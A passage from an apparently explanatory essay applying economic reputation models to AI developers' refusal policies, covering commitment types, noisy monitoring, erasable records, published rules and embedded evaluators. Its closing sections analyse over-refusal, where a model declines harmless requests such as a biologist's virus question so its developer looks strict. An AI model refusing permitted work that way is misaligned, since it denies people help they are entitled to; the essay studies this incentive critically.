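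In this model, a developer loses its reputation the first time requesters see it grant a request. The committed type never grants one, so the developer must be strategic, and requesters ignore any later refusals. Kreps and Wilson accept the criticism that they made reputation easy to destroy, and suggest that this fragility is part of what makes it powerful. A partial loss of reputation can also be enough to sustain refusals. A strategic developer will refuse as long as granting would reduce its total payoff in later periods by at least 1, so a concession only has to lower its reputation enough that some of the next requesters make requests.

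A real developer's concessions are harder to interpret. Anthropic's usage policy allows exceptions for certain government customers, so the company doesn't claim to be a type that refuses all prohibited uses to everyone. Outsiders could still think the company might be committed to something narrower, such as never helping anyone build a biological weapon. They would learn nothing about that commitment from a tailored contract with a police agency, but one known case of the company helping someone build such a weapon would be enough for them to rule it out.

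### Where the doubt comes from

Milgrom and Roberts give three reasons why a rival might reasonably suspect that a firm will stick to a policy, such as refusing, whatever the cost. The firm may be playing a larger game, of which the rival sees only a part. It may have bound itself in a way the rival doesn't know about. Firms also consist of many people with different aims, so their decisions need not maximise any single objective. All three reasons apply to AI developers, and the third applies because their founders, investors, safety staff and sales staff may want different things.

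A developer can also try to strengthen the suspicion. Earlier economists had asked what a monopolist could do before a rival arrived to make fighting profitable, such as building spare capacity. Kreps and Wilson argue that in a repeated game such steps need only make fighting possible and perhaps make it seem more likely to be profitable. By the same logic, a charter or a published list of prohibited uses can deter requests even if the developer remains free to grant them. In the game with 20 requesters, raising the initial reputation from 1% to 10% would deter three more of them and earn the developer another 6.

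The two 1982 models define the feared type differently. Kreps and Wilson's tough store chooses according to its own payoffs. It prefers fighting to giving way but could in principle do either, which allows some strange equilibria. In one example with two rivals, both types of store give way to the first rival because the second would interpret a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by assuming that fighting never makes a store look weaker. The problem doesn't arise in Milgrom and Roberts's model, where some stores simply follow a rule.

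Milgrom and Roberts also give different rivals different alternatives. Some have such poor prospects elsewhere that they enter even when they are certain of a fight. This fits AI better than a model in which nobody asks until near the end, because many people who probe a model's safeguards lose almost nothing if they fail, and no reputation would deter them. Milgrom and Roberts derive a limit on how often the other rivals will test a store that always fights. In their numerical example, none of these rivals enters unless it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 25%, so each fight at least quadruples the store's reputation. At most four of them then enter if the initial reputation is about one in a thousand, nine if it is one in a million, and 14 if it is one in a billion.

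### A guaranteed minimum payoff

The same counting argument works in a game without a last period. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that if outsiders give the committed type any positive probability, a sufficiently patient player earns close to its commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium. This holds even if outsiders also consider other types possible.

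In the deterrence game, suppose the developer refuses every request. A requester asks only if it thinks the chance of refusal is at most one half, so each refusal at least doubles the developer's reputation. Starting from 1%, six doublings bring it to 64%, and a seventh would bring it above 100%. The developer can therefore receive at most six requests, however long the game lasts. In general, the limit is ln(μ)/ln(0.5), rounded down, where μ is the initial reputation. For μ = 0.01, this is 6.6 before rounding.

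In those six periods the developer gets −1, and in every other period it gets 2. The worst case is that all six come at the start, when discounting gives them the most weight. Its average payoff, weighted so that 2 in every period counts as 2, is then

(1 − δ⁶) × (−1) + δ⁶ × 2 = 3δ⁶ − 1.

With δ = 0.99, the guaranteed payoff is about 1.82. The developer may have a better strategy than always refusing, but in equilibrium it can't earn less than always refusing would earn. The table gives the guaranteed payoff for other values.

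| Initial reputation | Most requests it can receive | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.19 | 1.91 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.59 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| One in a million | 19 | none | 1.48 | 1.94 |

"None" means that the formula gives a negative number, which is worse than the 0 a developer could get by granting everything. A tiny reputation is enough only if the developer is very patient.

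A developer's patience from one request to the next depends on how often requests arrive. Suppose it values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's. If it faces one costly request a year, six bad periods last six years, and its assured payoff is only 0.59. If it faces one a week, they last six weeks, and its assured payoff is about 1.96. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. Reputation is therefore a stronger reason to refuse everyday prompts than to refuse large contracts, which come up rarely. A reputation for the first is unlikely to carry over to the second, because a defence ministry has little reason to think that a company that refuses to provide bomb recipes will also turn down hundreds of millions of dollars.

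The guarantee also fails if the game may end too soon. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers cases where the players' own actions can end the game, as when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank defending it. The game may then end before the short-lived players have been wrong often enough to change their minds. A young AI company that could go bankrupt after refusing one large customer would face the same problem.

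Customers in the trust game also switch at one half, so they can hold back at most six times from a developer that always refuses and starts with a reputation of 1%. The developer earns 0 in those periods and 2 in all others, so it is guaranteed at least 2δ⁶, or 1.88 with δ = 0.99. Customers' doubt about its type therefore rules out most of the payoffs between 1 and 2 that were possible without that doubt. With δ = 0.9 the guarantee is only 1.06, barely more than the developer could get by granting every request.

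Customers learn much faster if they know exactly what a strategic developer would do in each period. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) shows that if the strategic developer doesn't randomise and the only other type is the committed one, its guarantee in this game is 2δ, or 1.8 when δ = 0.9, whatever its initial reputation. Either the strategic developer always refuses, or there is a first period in which customers expect it to grant the request. If it refuses in that period, they conclude that it is the committed type and trust it from then on, so it loses at most one period's trade.

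These results assume that outsiders see every refusal and concession clearly and that nobody makes a request in the hope of influencing later periods. Levine and Fudenberg add that their theorem needs adjusting when the players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same from outside. For example, nobody can tell whether a developer that receives no requests would have refused them. This doesn't hurt the developer in the deterrence game, where it wants to be left alone. It would matter in a version of the trust game where refusals became visible only after a customer had entrusted something to the developer. If customers never did so, the developer could remain distrusted forever.

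### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem concerns the developer's payoff, and a developer can earn its commitment payoff without always refusing. Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, calculate the lowest frequency with which a patient strategic player can take the committed type's action in equilibrium. For the trust game's payoffs, this minimum is one third. In an equilibrium that reaches it, customers entrust in about two thirds of all periods, and the developer refuses in half of those, earning 2.5 on average. In the remaining third, customers expect the developer to grant requests, so they don't entrust, and it earns 1. Its overall average is 2, the same as from refusing every time. In other equilibria the developer almost always refuses, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium is played.

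More demanding customers raise the lowest possible frequency of refusals. If they entrusted only when they expected a refusal at least 80% of the time, it would rise from one third to two thirds. Li and Pei suggest that a regulator could use this by subsidising customers who choose the cheaper product, because customers would then choose the expensive one only if they expected more effort. In the AI version, the subsidy would go to customers who hold back. In Li and Pei's analysis of market entry, a small subsidy for entrants makes an incumbent that wants to deter them fight more often in the worst equilibrium, but a large one makes them enter regardless, and the incumbent then stops fighting.

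A long record of refusals need not convince anyone that the developer has principles. Wolitzky notes that outsiders who see persistent behaviour become convinced only that it will continue, which is enough to make them respond to it. In the game with 20 requesters, the probability they assign to the developer being principled is still 1% after 14 quiet periods. Requesters stay away because they expect either type to refuse, so they remain 99% sure that the developer is strategic and that its refusals will become unreliable once few requests remain. A hospital that entrusts its records to a developer because it expects the refusals to continue should worry about the company's finances at least as much as about its values.

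### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested these models by paying people to play the games. *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) used a lending game that resembles the trust game. A lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who gets a loan decides whether to repay it. Each game had eight rounds, and subjects played many games. The experimenters gave each borrower a small chance of having payoffs that made repaying more attractive. The other borrowers, who were the majority, earned more in a single round by keeping the money. In equilibrium, even they should repay in the early rounds and default more and more often towards the end.

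After many repetitions, subjects behaved roughly like this, but borrowers repaid more often than they should have and kept repaying until later in the game. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this as rational behaviour by assuming that lenders came to the laboratory believing that another 17% of borrowers would prefer to repay, in addition to those the experimenters had given that preference. In the deterrence game, a reputation of 17% would keep requesters away while three or more remained, compared with seven or more for a reputation of 1%.

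This explanation didn't hold up well. Other experimenters who repeated the lending game with the same payoffs got similar results. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, subjects responded in a direction the theory didn't predict, and the extra belief needed to explain their behaviour differed from the original 17%. The theory's predictions about payoffs are counterintuitive. In the finite deterrence game, for example, making quiet periods more valuable to the developer changes only how often indifferent requesters ask, not how often the developer refuses when asked, because the rate of asking has to keep the developer indifferent too. Real people may well respond to their own payoffs more directly.

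In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested the chain-store game with one monopolist facing eight different entrants in turn. "Strong" monopolists always did better by fighting, while "weak" ones did better in any single round by giving way. Weak monopolists frequently fought all the early entrants, as the reputation models predict. But they also fought in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists to imitate. If everyone had taken the payoffs at face value, backward induction would have ruled out this fighting. The result supports Selten's guess that people would try deterrence anyway, though it doesn't establish why. The researchers rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more specific predictions and found important departures from more general models of the same kind.

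*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) used the same payoffs to test whether people fight more when they expect to face more opponents. Subjects at Princeton University played as defenders or entrants, under neutral labels, and each defender faced either four or eight entrants, one after another. One third of defenders had payoffs that made fighting the better choice. The rest, the uncommitted defenders, earned 160 by giving way to a challenger and 70 by fighting. Entrants knew the odds of facing each type and could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges. The theory predicts that uncommitted defenders will give way to the first three entrants much more often when they face four entrants than when they face eight.

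Defenders in the short game were just as likely to fight early on as those in the long one. Compared with the equilibrium, defenders fought too little against early entrants and too much against late ones. They fought more as they gained experience, but some kept playing poorly. Tingley and Walter suggest that some subjects cared less about money than the model assumes and that others had trouble working out the best strategy.

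The entrants behaved more as predicted. Those who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge it than those who had not. This is evidence that concessions would harm AI developers by inviting further demands, but weaker evidence that the developers would foresee the harm in time. Tingley and Walter warn that students in a laboratory may not behave like national leaders, and the evidence on governments is mixed. They cite research in which governments that had been tough with some separatists deterred others, but also three works in which reputations did not appear to influence how leaders behaved, even when the leaders had believed they would.

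## What outsiders can see, and why reputations wear out

The guarantees of the previous section assume that outsiders see everything the developer did in earlier periods, but they see far less of what a real AI developer does. Most conversations with a model are private, and a defence ministry can classify a contract, so the public may never learn which safeguards, if any, the developer dropped. Under what game theorists call imperfect monitoring, outsiders observe only a signal, such as a news story or a leaked document, which depends partly on the developer's conduct and partly on chance.

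Customers can test a model themselves, but the test may not show them what other people get. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 with 100 sensitive statements in October 2025. The statements covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and topics such as drugs and violence. Each model received every statement through both its public website and its API, the programming interface that businesses use to build on a model. GPT-4o then judged how far each of the 400 responses held something back. It classed 18% of responses from each website as moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's API and 13% from ChatGPT's.

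The exact rates are uncertain. A classifier the team trained for this purpose labelled 82% of the website responses and 58% of the API responses as moderated. The automated judges agreed with the human annotators about moderation in only 14% to 62% of cases. The team also submitted each statement only once through each interface, and a model may answer differently on a second try. But GPT-4o and the classifier both rated the websites as stricter, and according to Lipphardt and colleagues, neither company discloses the difference. A journalist who tries a few sensitive questions on the website may therefore overestimate how often the developer refuses its business customers.

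### Punishment when reports are unreliable

Suppose customers in the trust game never see what the developer did and only read one report about it after each period. The report is good with probability *a* if the developer refused and with a lower probability *b* if it granted the request. In the trigger strategy, customers could miss a concession but never suspected one that hadn't happened, so *a* was 1. Here *a* is less than 1, so even a developer that refuses every request gets some bad reports.

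Take a developer that everyone knows to be strategic. Granting a request earns it 1 more today and lowers the chance of a good report by *a* − *b*. A bad report therefore has to cost it at least 1/(*a* − *b*) in later trade, or it will grant. But a developer that refuses also gets a bad report with probability 1 − *a*, so the punishments cost it (1 − *a*)/(*a* − *b*) per period on average. The most it can earn, even if it is very patient, is

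2 − (1 − *a*)/(*a* − *b*).

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) gives this formula for cases where the result is above 1, which is what the developer can get by granting every request. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, the developer can average 1.86. With *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 1/3, the formula gives exactly 1. Mailath and Samuelson report that in this case there is only one equilibrium, in which the developer grants every request, however patient it is.

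Customers' doubt about the developer's type helps here too. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, Fudenberg and Levine (1992) extended their earlier guarantee to signals of this kind. The main condition is that customers could tell a developer that refuses from one that grants if they read enough reports. A sufficiently patient strategic developer is then again guaranteed a payoff close to 2 in the trust game.

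Customers learn much more slowly from reports than from seeing the developer's actions. To measure how slowly, Mailath and Samuelson calculate the customers' prediction errors using relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an event's true probability and the probability the customers gave it. If the developer always refuses, the expected errors in predicting the reports add up to at most −ln(μ) over the whole game, where μ is the developer's initial reputation. For a reputation of 1%, this limit is about 4.6.

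With *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 1/3, a customer who holds back expects a good report with a probability of at most one half, when the true probability is two thirds. The error in each such period is at least

(2/3) × ln(4/3) + (1/3) × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.057.

Customers can therefore hold back in about 81 periods on average (4.6/0.057). If they saw every action, the error would be at least ln(2) (about 0.69), and they could hold back in no more than six periods. The table shows what a developer with a reputation of 1% can count on.

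| Discount factor | Customers see every action | Customers see noisy reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| 0.9999 | 2.00 | 1.98 |

The first row shows 1, the developer's payoff from granting everything, because the theorem guarantees no more than that at this level of patience. In the second row, noise lowers the guarantee from 1.99 to 1.84. But if outsiders were certain of its type, a developer with such noisy reports would get only 1, so a reputation helps it more in relative terms.

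Outsiders may also learn about the developer's type directly, for example from former employees. Mailath and Samuelson consider a game in which customers see every action and also receive an independent hint about the type in each period. If the hint is right 60% of the time, a very patient strategic developer is still guaranteed a payoff of about 1.77 in the trust game. At 70%, the guarantee falls to 1.02, and above roughly 78% it is worthless.

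### How a strategic developer loses its reputation

The guarantee doesn't mean that the reputation lasts. Cripps and colleagues proved that under imperfect monitoring, customers almost surely discover in the end that a strategic developer is strategic. This happens in every Nash equilibrium and at every discount factor. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Every report is possible whatever the developer does, so no single report proves anything.
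- Customers could identify any fixed pattern of behaviour from enough reports.
- Customers have one best reply to the committed type, and a strategic developer facing that reply would rather do something else.

The trust game with noisy reports meets all three conditions, since a developer whose customers trust it earns more by granting requests than by refusing them. The deterrence game doesn't meet the third, because a developer loses nothing by planning to refuse requests while nobody makes any.

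In the trust game, a good reputation tempts a developer to grant requests, and granting them eventually destroys the reputation. Suppose a developer's reputation has reached 99% and customers expect a strategic developer to grant the next request. With *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 1/3, a bad report halves the odds that the developer is committed, from 99 to 1 to about 50 to 1. Its reputation falls only to 98%, and customers keep entrusting. If it granted every request from then on, its reputation would fall below one half once it had received seven more bad reports than good ones. That would take 21 periods on average, and the developer would earn 3 instead of 2 in each.

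The full proof works by contradiction. Suppose a strategic developer's reputation never died out. Customers keep receiving reports, so they can stay unsure about its type only if they expect both types to behave alike, which means refusing. They therefore entrust, and eventually even an unbroken run of bad reports would take a long time to change their minds. Once the developer works this out, it grants requests, because it gains 1 immediately and any loss is too far off to matter. But customers can follow the same reasoning, so they can't have expected refusals.

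The developer may make these concessions rarely. Wolitzky explains that it could get a payoff of almost 2 by always refusing, but does even better by occasionally granting requests, which it does infinitely often. If customers saw every action, the first concession would expose the developer, and fear of exposure could keep it refusing forever. Noisy reports remove that fear because a single small concession barely hurts its reputation.

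### Early payoffs and the distant future

A strategic developer can thus be sure of both a high payoff and the eventual loss of its reputation. These results are compatible because the payoff is an average calculated at the start, with later periods counting for less. With δ = 0.999, all the periods after the 10,000th carry less than 0.01% of the total weight. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria of the noisy trust game in which a patient developer averages more than 1.75, yet almost certainly ends up granting every request to customers who no longer entrust it with anything.

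The guarantee also weakens as the developer's reputation falls. With δ = 0.999 and the same reports, the guarantee exceeds 1 if the reputation is above about one in two trillion. With δ = 0.99, it exceeds 1 only if the reputation is above 6%. A strategic developer's reputation eventually falls below any such level and stays there.

A hospital that signs up in the developer's fifteenth year doesn't care how much the developer benefited from refusing requests in the first five. Cripps and colleagues point out that short-lived players may therefore care how late they arrive. They often can't tell, because how far a reputation has worn out depends on the number of informative reports that have appeared, not on the number of years. A company that has answered billions of private messages but faced only a few publicised disputes could still be near the beginning of that process.

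### Developers that may have changed

Customers can learn a developer's type for good only if the type never changes. But founders leave, investors gain control, and boards dismiss executives. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) allow for a small chance in every period that a new player replaces the long-lived player unnoticed. They derive a minimum payoff for the long-lived player that holds after any history, even a disastrous one.

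Suppose such a change has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each period, and 1% of new managements are committed. The developer's reputation then can't stay far below one in 100,000, however bad its record, because a committed management might have just taken over. With δ = 0.999 and the same noisy reports, Mailath and Samuelson's formula guarantees the developer about 1.56 from any point onwards. If changes are much rarer, the developer has to be more patient to get the same protection.

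Customers' fear that a firm will change for the worse can have a similar effect. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model in which a competent firm tries to show that it isn't inept. If firms never change, customers become so sure that a firm is competent that new reports hardly affect their opinion, and in the equilibria the model allows, the firm stops making an effort. If an inept owner might take over at any time, a competent firm has to keep proving itself. By this argument, a developer whose customers worry about its next chief executive has more reason to keep refusing than one whose customers trust it completely.

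A developer with a lasting incentive to refuse can still have an unstable record. In a model by Phelan, which Mailath and Samuelson adapt to the trust game, customers see every action but know that the developer may have changed. Suppose the chance of a change is 1% per period and 10% of newcomers are committed. A concession lowers the developer's reputation to 0.1%, and nine refusals in a row raise it above one half. Once it reaches that point, a strategic developer grants the next request, but it seldom gets there because until then it grants requests at random more than half the time. A long run of refusals is therefore good evidence of commitment, but customers lose most from a strategic developer just after they have come to trust it.

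### Customers with short memories

A reputation can also last because customers forget. In Mailath and Samuelson's simplest example, based on work by Liu, each customer sees only what the developer did in the previous period, and at least half of all developers are committed. A strategic developer always grants a request after a refusal, and refuses half the time after a concession. Customers always entrust after a refusal, and after a concession they entrust with probability (2δ − 1)/(2δ), which is 44% when δ is 0.9.

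In the long run, this strategic developer refuses only one request in three. Its average payoff is still 2, the commitment payoff, if it starts with a clean record. Customers know that some developers behave like this, but they can't tell which ones from one period's record.

Liu and Skrzypacz extend the idea to customers who see the last several periods. As Wolitzky describes their model, trust grows gradually after each abuse, and the long-lived player abuses it again as soon as the record is clean. This happens only if abuse becomes more profitable as trust grows. An AI developer might fit this description if a hospital gives it more data as trust grows, and a government or an advertiser would pay more for that data.

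*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) assumes the opposite, that a seller gains less from misbehaving when customers trust it. This could hold for a developer with so much ordinary business that one more questionable contract hardly matters. Customers in Pei's model see how many times the seller misbehaved in its last few actions, but not when. A patient seller then gets at least its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if customers can see only one past action. It has no reason to exploit a good reputation and rebuild it later, because if rebuilding is worth the effort when customers distrust it, keeping the reputation is at least as worthwhile when they trust it.

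Longer memories can make customers more forgiving. Suppose they see the last ten periods, and the developer grants a request once every ten periods. Each customer sees one concession, concludes that the developer is strategic, and estimates the chance of a concession today at about 10%. The customer still entrusts, so the developer can keep making concessions without losing customers. Pei shows that the seller behaves well in almost every period of every equilibrium only when memories are short enough to prevent such patterns.

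Archives of AI companies' conduct are long and searchable, so these reputation models describe what people pay attention to better than what they could find out. A business choosing an AI model may look only at the past year's news. A regulator can look much further back, and the argument about longer memories doesn't justify ignoring what it finds, because the regulator knows when each event happened, unlike the customers in Pei's model.

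### Records that the developer can erase

Concessions can go unseen by chance or be forgotten, but a developer can also hide them deliberately, by settling a complaint in exchange for silence or putting a confidentiality clause in a contract. The non-disparagement terms that OpenAI dropped after Vox's investigation would have discouraged former employees from talking.

In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) studies a firm that can pay to erase its latest action from its record. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases anything, while an opportunistic firm does whatever is most profitable. Customers see the actions that remain, but they don't know how many are missing or how old the firm is. Pei cites research in which 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive even though many customers were dissatisfied, which suggests that bad reviews are often missing.

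The result holds only if erasing a concession lowers the developer's payoff less than refusing does. In the trust game, refusing lowers it by 1. If erasing lowers it by 0.1, a strategic developer that grants a request and erases the concession gets 0.9 more than it would by refusing, and its record stays the same. Refusing adds an entry to its record, so it refuses only if that entry is worth at least 0.9 to it.

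With δ = 0.99, each new entry has to raise the developer's average later payoff by about 0.009. That average always stays between 1 and 3, so it can increase by this much at most 220 times, and a strategic developer will never build a clean record longer than 220 entries.

An honest developer's record keeps growing as long as it stays in business. Suppose 90% of developers are honest and a developer lasts 10,000 periods on average. Only about 2% of the honest ones have records of fewer than 220 entries. If all the strategic developers have clean records that short, only about one in six developers with such a record is honest. Customers therefore have good reason to distrust a developer with a short record, even though most developers are honest.

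Strategic developers then have trouble starting a reputation. Short records become more believable only if some of these developers drop out by leaving a concession on their record. Customers then know they are strategic, and they earn about 1 per period. They would drop out only if continuing to build a reputation would earn them no more. Every strategic developer's expected payoff at the start must therefore be close to 1, even though those that build a long record eventually earn more than 2. Developers who can erase records still have an incentive to refuse, but nearly all of the profit from refusing is gone.

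Showing customers less of the record doesn't solve the problem. In Pei's model, honest firms can adopt any rule for disclosing part of their history, such as half of it. If honest firms are too rare for customers to trust an unknown firm, a long-lived opportunistic firm still earns close to the minimum under every such rule. A developer's promise never to hide a concession has little value for the same reason: customers can't tell whether it is keeping the promise.

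These conclusions depend on outsiders being unable to tell that something has been erased from the record. Blacked-out pages in a contract show them that something is missing, but a settled complaint they never heard about leaves no sign. Classified work falls in between, because the public often knows that a developer has a contract but not what it allows.

### Published rules and their revisions

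Published rules make a developer's conduct easier to interpret. Without them, an outsider who sees a model answer a dangerous question can't tell whether the developer made a concession or had never meant to refuse. Since May 2024, OpenAI has published dated versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI warned that its production models didn't yet fully reflect the document. A broken rule is therefore a noisy signal about the developer, since the cause may be faulty training rather than a change of policy.

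Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies more on judgement. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. One transcript can show that a model broke a firm rule, but outsiders need many to notice a change in how it weighs several considerations. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, so outsiders can learn little from it about what the company would accept in a model built for a particular government.

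A developer can also change a rule before granting a request the rule would have forbidden. It then breaks no rule, but outsiders can see the change if the old text survives. Revisions are weak evidence on their own, because a company that learns from experience will also revise its rules. They are more informative when they loosen a restriction shortly before a customer benefits from the change.

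Some rules state in advance when the developer may relax them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks from its models, allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar exception, which applied if a rival passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote that policy, separating what it planned to do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

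With such a clause, even a fully committed developer refuses only while its rivals do. If customers are certain that a developer will follow its rules but see a 60% chance that a rival will trigger the exception, they put the chance of a refusal at only 40%, and in the trust game they hold back. The clause also makes concessions harder to interpret. If outsiders can't check what the rival did, a strategic developer can claim the exception and keep its reputation. The promise to announce any adjustment helps because outsiders then at least know when to start checking.

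### Outside evaluators

Evaluators with access to a company can see some of what its customers can't. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

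OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

Such reports help more if they can prove good conduct. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, considers buyers who see only a few of a seller's past actions and otherwise learn from earlier buyers' choices. If buyers start out distrustful, one good action changes the next buyer's choice only slightly. A patient seller will accept this slow progress, but in some equilibria winning trust takes so long that the seller's reputation earns it almost nothing. Letting each buyer see a few more past actions doesn't rule out these equilibria.

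A regulator can rule them out by inspecting even a small share of products and certifying the good ones, provided that nobody can forge a certificate. Publicising only the failures doesn't work. Suppose an inspector checks 5% of a developer's decisions. If the inspector announces only concessions, silence follows every refusal and 95% of concessions, so silence raises the odds that the developer refused by only about 5%. If the inspector certifies refusals instead, only 5% of refusals receive a certificate, but each certificate proves that the developer refused.

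A report by an embedded evaluator falls short of such a certificate. It may mention no concession because there was none, because the concession was outside the agreed scope, or because the company redacted it. A narrow right to redact confidential details does little damage if the report marks each redaction and describes the kind of information removed. An unmarked redaction would work like an erasure in Pei's other model. Delays also matter, because customers can't react to a concession until they hear of it.

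The access terms cover how companies test and operate their models, but customers might want to know more than that. An evaluator could discover that a company had weakened a safeguard without learning that a ministry had requested the change. Evaluators also have their own reputations to consider, because they depend on the companies for access. A company may prefer evaluators who are easy to work with, even though they are useful to the public only if they are willing to report bad news.

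### When a developer's own word is enough

Outside checks cost money, and for minor claims a good reputation may make them unnecessary. In *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, Kido and Ohtsubo (2026) studied 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards. A seller can pay a grading company to certify a card's condition, describe the condition for free, or make no claim. Sellers with better reputations were more likely to rely on their own description, and sellers of more valuable cards were more likely to pay for grading. A good reputation was also associated with a higher price for cards that sellers described themselves, but not for certified cards.

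Their model explains this with a simple comparison. Let *V* be the value of a good card, ρ the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and π the share of cards that are good. (Here ρ measures past feedback and isn't the probability of a committed type.) A bad card is worth nothing, but a seller who makes no claim still gets the average price, π*V*. Lying about a bad card raises the price to *V* and costs the seller φρ in lost reputation, where φ measures how severe the damage is. Sellers therefore tell the truth as long as

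*V* < φρ/(1 − π).

With the paper's values of π = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, buyers can fully believe a seller with the best possible reputation about cards worth up to 0.71. At half that reputation, the limit is 0.36. Certification costs 0.2, and a seller with a good card prefers to certify it once its value is 0.29 above the limit. For cards between those two values, sellers still rely on their own descriptions, but some lie and buyers only partly believe them.

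For an AI developer, *V* corresponds to what it could gain by falsely claiming that it refuses. A developer's statement that it blocks some minor misuse may be credible on its own, since a lie would earn little and could damage its reputation. A claim that it kept its safeguards in a contract worth billions needs outside confirmation. On this account, a developer with a better reputation can be believed about larger contracts without an auditor, but no reputation is enough for every contract.

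The comparison with trading cards makes audits of AI developers look more reliable than they are. In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, a bad card can never get a certificate, and a card in a sealed case stays in the condition that the grader saw. But an AI developer can change its model, filters or contract the day after the evaluators publish their report, so a certificate of its refusals is reliable only while somebody keeps checking.

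## Refusing harmless requests in order to look strict

Customers in the trust game want the developer to refuse every request, so refusing both serves them well and makes the developer look strict. But some real customers want an answer, such as a biologist who asks about a virus for a vaccine study. Refusing a harmless request like this is called over-refusal. Outsiders who can't tell the study from an attempt to build a weapon see only that the model answered a question about a virus. A developer that worries about what they will conclude may refuse the biologist too.

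Economists call the extreme form of this problem "bad reputation". *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market where a seller's wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade, even though the seller and the customers want the same thing.

### The honest mechanic

A motorist decides whether to take a car to a mechanic. The car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist gets *u* from the right repair and −*w* from the wrong one, where *w* is larger than *u*. If the motorist expects the same repair whatever is wrong with the car, the motorist stays away and both sides get 0. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, so in a single encounter the motorist comes and the mechanic does the right repair. In the repeated game, each motorist comes only once and can see which repairs the mechanic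 did before, but not whether the cars needed them.

If there is also a small chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine, each new engine, even a necessary one, makes motorists more suspicious. A tune-up proves that the mechanic is honest, because the crook never does one. After enough new engines in a row, motorists would stop coming. Just before that point, an honest mechanic who finds a ruined engine has a reason to do a useless tune-up instead. The mechanic and the motorist each lose *w*, but future customers learn that the mechanic is honest and keep coming.

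The next motorist can predict that a crook will replace the engine and an honest mechanic will do a tune-up, whatever the engine's condition. Neither is worth hiring, so the motorist stays away. Customers now leave after one fewer engine replacement, which gives the honest mechanic the same reason to do the wrong repair one replacement earlier, and the motorist at that point the same reason to stay away. The reasoning repeats until even the first motorist doesn't come.

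In *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) contrasts the honest mechanic, who can stand out only by harming customers, with good firms in other models, which stand out by working harder and so benefit their customers.

### A developer with borderline requests

This unpublished example applies Ely and Välimäki's model, which is not about AI, to an AI developer. In each period, the developer sells its AI model to a different university, where somebody makes one borderline request that is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. The university wants the AI model to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. The developer can tell them apart, but outsiders see only whether it granted the request. The table shows what the university gets.

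| The developer's policy | Harmless request | Harmful request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant harmless requests, refuse harmful ones | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grant everything | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Refuse everything | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

If a university doesn't sign up, both it and the developer get 0. A careful developer is a strategic type with the same payoffs as the university, while a lax developer grants every request. The developer's reputation here is the probability that it is lax, which outsiders initially put at 1%.

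A careful developer that answers correctly grants half of its requests, while a lax one grants them all, so each grant doubles the odds that the developer is lax. Universities would tolerate the risk until the probability that the developer is lax passed two thirds. Seven grants in a row would raise that probability to 56%, and an eighth would raise it to 72%. A careful developer has only a 1 in 256 chance of getting eight harmless requests at the start, so the danger of being mistaken for a lax one looks remote.

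But after seven grants, the developer earns only 1 from granting another harmless request, because universities then stop signing up. Refusing it costs 2 now but proves that the developer isn't lax. If universities then trust the developer and δ is 0.9, its later earnings are worth 9 today, so refusing brings a total of 7. The developer therefore refuses, and it would refuse a harmful request as well. The eighth university expects −0.5 from either type of developer and doesn't sign up.

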